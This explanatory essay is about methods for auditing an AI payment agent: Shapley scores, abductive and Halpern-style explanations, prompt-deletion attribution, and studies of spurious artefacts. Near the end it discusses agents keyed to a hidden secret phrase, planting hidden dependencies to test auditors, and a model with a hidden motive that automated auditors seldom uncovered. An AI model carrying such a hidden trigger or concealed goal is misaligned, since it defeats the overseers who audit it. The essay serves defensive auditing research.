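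These results show that misleading scores exist, not that they are common. Huang and Marques-Silva prove a general lower bound, which implies that at least 65,534 of the roughly 10¹⁵⁴ functions of nine yes-or-no inputs give a relevant input a score of zero in some case. They describe their bounds as loose, so the true share could be much larger, but we can't infer from the bounds how often a trained model would have the problem.

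*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that Shapley values mislead partly because they average over sets of inputs that shouldn't count. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proposes scoring inputs from the full list of abductive explanations instead, so that an input scores zero only if it is irrelevant. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes "corrected SHAP scores", which keep Shapley's formula but change the quantity it divides among the inputs.

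### The choice of input space

None of these corrections removes the problem with constants, because a guarantee "whatever values the other inputs take" depends on which values we allow. Choosing the input space therefore raises the same problem as choosing the comparison set. Over all four combinations of match and authority, the only abductive explanation of a payment is {match, authority}. If we assume that the authority is fixed at 1, the match alone guarantees payment and the authority becomes irrelevant.

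An abductive explanation comes with a proof, which can make it look more trustworthy than a score, but the proof covers only the assumed input space. If we fix the authority, the proof that a match guarantees payment is equally valid for the agent that ignores its authority. An auditor therefore needs to see the assumed input space along with the explanation.

She could try to avoid the choice by allowing every possible input, but this causes other problems. The algorithms that Huang and Marques-Silva use for their examples work from a complete table of inputs and outputs, which has about a billion rows for 30 yes-or-no inputs. For a language model, allowing any text would make most explanations useless, because no short passage in the prompt guarantees payment if the rest could include a sentence that withdraws the agent's authority.

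Joseph Halpern's definition of explanation makes the choice explicit. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply it to programs that label pictures. The definition is relative to a set K of contexts, which are the situations under consideration. Some facts X explain an outcome relative to K if they meet four conditions:

1. Making X true produces the outcome in every context in K.
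2. In every context in K that contains both X and the outcome, at least one fact in X is part of an actual cause of the outcome. This is a version of the Halpern–Pearl notion of cause that Miller also built on.
3. No smaller set of facts meets the first two conditions.
4. At least one context in K contains both X and the outcome.

Chockler and Halpern prove that the second condition follows from the others when the inputs don't affect one another and some setting of them would change the outcome. The explanations of the agent's payments are then the same as the abductive ones, with K as the input space. If K contains all four combinations, the match and the authority together explain a payment. If K contains only the two combinations in the log, the match alone explains it.

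The definition also has a probabilistic version, in which X only has to produce the outcome in a large enough share of contexts. Suppose the agent lacks authority in one context in 1,000, regardless of whether the invoice matches. The match then produces payment in 99.9% of contexts. If the required share is 99.9%, the match is the whole explanation, but if it is 99.95%, the explanation must also include the authority.

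Chockler and Halpern discuss a medical case with the same difficulty. Brain tumours are so rare in the general population that almost any single pixel could "explain" why a program labelled a scan "no tumour", since nearly all scans with that pixel value get the same label. They recommend taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors suspected of having a tumour, and requiring shares very close to 100%. They also suggest restricting K to images in which only the most suspicious regions vary. The auditor could similarly draw her contexts from periods when the company was changing its permissions, when missing authority would be less rare.

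### Deleting parts of a prompt

A language-model agent has no fixed list of inputs, but an auditor can treat each sentence of its prompt as one. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method for finding the sentences that led a model to give a particular response:

1. Delete a random selection of sentences from the context, so that each has a 50% chance of staying.
2. Calculate how probable the original response is with what remains.
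3. Repeat this with other random selections.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the probability, on a logarithmic scale, from which sentences are present. Each sentence's weight in the formula is its score.

The fitting procedure favours formulas with few non-zero weights, because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with a 98-sentence context, 32 random deletions were enough to fit the formula. Two sentences accounted for most of an answer about the weather in Antarctica, and removing both had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects.

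Cohen-Wang and colleagues split each prompt into a context and a query and deleted parts of the context only. In their main experiments, the contexts were Wikipedia articles, collections of documents and news stories, so those experiments give no evidence about standing instructions. But the method doesn't need to compare different prompts, so it can score a sentence that appears in every prompt, such as the authority clause, if the auditor counts that sentence as part of the context.

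For the agent that respects its authority, the linear formula that best fits the four combinations is −1/4 + a/2 + b/2. The match and the authority get equal weights. For the agent that ignores its authority, the weights are 1 and 0. The formula can't represent the interaction, and it predicts 3/4 of a payment when both conditions hold, but its weights do distinguish the two agents. (Here we fitted the payment itself, not a probability on a logarithmic scale.)

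Random deletion works less well when an agent needs many conditions at once. If the agent needs ten sentences to make a payment, random deletion leaves all ten in place in only one of 1,024 tries on average. There is then a 97% chance that none of 32 tries produces the payment, which leaves the formula little to fit. Deleting one sentence at a time would find all ten in ten tries, but would miss any sentence that has a duplicate.

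Later work mostly reduces the computation required. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effects of deleting sources one at a time, for example by using a smaller model to discard unpromising sources first. If the smaller model doesn't follow a standing rule that the larger one does, it may discard the source that contains the rule. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses attention to predict the effects of deletion.

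Methods designed for agents can also leave out the standing instructions. Qian and colleagues score each step by how much it raises the probability of the final action compared with the step before. The first step, which can be the system prompt, has nothing before it, so it gets no score. In one of their cases, a financial assistant is instructed to be extremely frugal but recommends a $1,000 chair. The highest score goes to a message in which the user reports that an expensive laptop had been worth the money. The scores explain well what changed the assistant's advice, but they can't show how much the instruction to be frugal still affected it.

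Within a high-scoring step, they score each sentence by adding two numbers. *Drop* is how much the log-probability of the action falls when they delete the sentence. *Hold* is the log-probability with only that sentence present, minus the log-probability with the whole context. We can work out both for an agent that acts with probability 0.99 when its conditions are met and 0.01 otherwise:

| Sentence | Drop | Hold | Score |
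|---|---|---|---|
| Needed together with another sentence | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 |
| Enough by itself, but duplicated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Needed together with another sentence, and duplicated | 0 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | −4.6 | −4.6 |

Only the ranking matters here. The combined score correctly ranks the first two kinds of sentence above an irrelevant one, whereas Drop alone would miss the second kind. But an authority clause that appears in both the agent's instructions and its tool description belongs to the third kind because the agent also needs a match, so the clause gets the same score as an irrelevant sentence.

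*TRACE* (2026) uses a language model instead of deletion. The model reads the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs backwards from the final response and looks for the earliest step where something went wrong. *TRACE* identifies the sources behind each decision from the agent's own reasoning and doesn't separately inspect the files in the agent's context, so it could miss a rule that the agent follows without mentioning.

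Researchers measuring the effect of standing instructions have usually chosen for themselves which part to remove. The effects range from large drops in *TraceBench* to almost nothing in an earlier study that deleted reminders about minimal access, so an auditor can't assume either result.

### Conditions nobody has thought of

An auditor can test every sentence in a prompt by deleting it, without having to guess which ones matter. Deletion doesn't work for text that is absent from the prompt, or for facts about the surroundings that the prompt doesn't record. The auditor has to think of those conditions before she can vary them.

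In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) study a similar problem with images. They consider a hospital that adds a timestamp to its X-rays. If developers suspect that a cancer-detection model uses the timestamp, they can compare its predictions with and without it. But nobody can anticipate every such artefact, so people use attribution maps in the hope of noticing something odd.

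To test whether attribution maps can be trusted, one study randomly reassigned the labels of bird photographs, altered the photographs that had one of the two labels, for instance by adding a watermark, and trained models on the results. A model could do well only by detecting the alteration, so a correct map should give the altered region nearly all of the credit. None of the five methods tested did so consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. The methods were also often better at crediting the presence of a watermark than its absence, although a model can base its decision on either.

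Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, every image in one class had an artefact (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). They counted a model as reliant on the artefact if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

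When the images contained a visible artefact and the researchers knew where it was, the attribution maps usually highlighted it. For the hospital tag in the bone-age task, the maps' similarity to a correct map ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps for normal models, which didn't use the tag, also tended to highlight it, and no method reliably revealed when a model relied on the blur.

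The researchers simulated an *unknown* artefact by using only images without it. An auditor is in the same position if the log never contains the hidden phrase that would make an agent pay. The researchers compared maps from models that relied on the artefact with maps from normal models, and concluded that the maps didn't reliably reveal the reliance.

They also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The researchers warned half of the participants about possible artefacts. These are the median ratings:

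| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the explanations made people at most slightly more doubtful about the reliant model, and no group clearly rejected it. With a warning, only the group given concept scores clearly rejected it. These scores measure how much a prediction depends on concepts listed in advance, so they can expose an artefact only if it is on the list.

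Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute part of this conclusion. They point out that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. In their tests, attribution maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to a correct map. They therefore replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 normal models on simple images, then trained the classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model it came from. They tested the classifier on models it hadn't seen.

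With attribution maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On images from the affected class that didn't contain the artefact, it was right 84% to 90% of the time. The maps therefore contain information about an absent artefact, often in a form that people can't see. But the classifier needed 70 models of each kind to learn from, and somebody had to choose the artefact to train those models. The result shows that comparing models can reveal a hidden dependence, but not how to find one that nobody has planted.

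### Finding candidates to test

An auditor can most easily find candidates for these tests in the data they already have. Every log column with only one value is a candidate, and so is every sentence that appears in all of the agent's prompts. An attribution method gives such a column no score, but a few lines of code can list them all.

Methods that search for associations are less useful here. Adebayo and colleagues mention one by Gregory Plumb and colleagues (2021) that searches a dataset for patterns a model might have learned and then tries to identify the spurious ones. A condition that holds in every case isn't associated with anything in the dataset, so such a search would miss it.

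To find conditions outside the log, the auditor can list what must be true for a payment to be *right*. The order must be genuine, the goods must have arrived, and the agent must still be authorized to pay. Some of these facts may not appear in any of the agent's inputs, so the auditor would have to check them against the company's records.

An investigator can also compare the agent's training conditions with those it is used in. Anything that was constant in training but varies in use, like the coin's position in CoinRun, is a strong candidate for something the agent relies on. If she can train more copies of the agent, she can vary one of these constants at a time and see whether the copies behave differently.

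The agent's weights can also suggest what to test. In the single-unit version, which computes ReLU(a + b − 1), the authority input has a weight of 1. It would have a weight of 0 in a unit that ignores authority, so an auditor can tell the two units apart by reading their weights, without running either. A unit that detects a secret phrase would also have a weight for it, even if the phrase never occurs in the log. In a large model, most behavior depends on many weights, and later layers can cancel the effect of earlier ones, so a weight is only a reason to run a test.

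These tests don't show how many dependencies the auditor has missed, but she can estimate the number by having a colleague plant some. Suppose the colleague builds 20 hidden dependencies into copies of the agent, and the auditor finds 12 of them, or 60%. If she also finds six that nobody planted, there may be about ten unplanted dependencies in total, with four still undiscovered. The estimate assumes that natural dependencies are as easy to find as planted ones, and they may well be harder. Even planted ones can be difficult to find. The automated auditors in Anthropic's test seldom uncovered the model's hidden motive.
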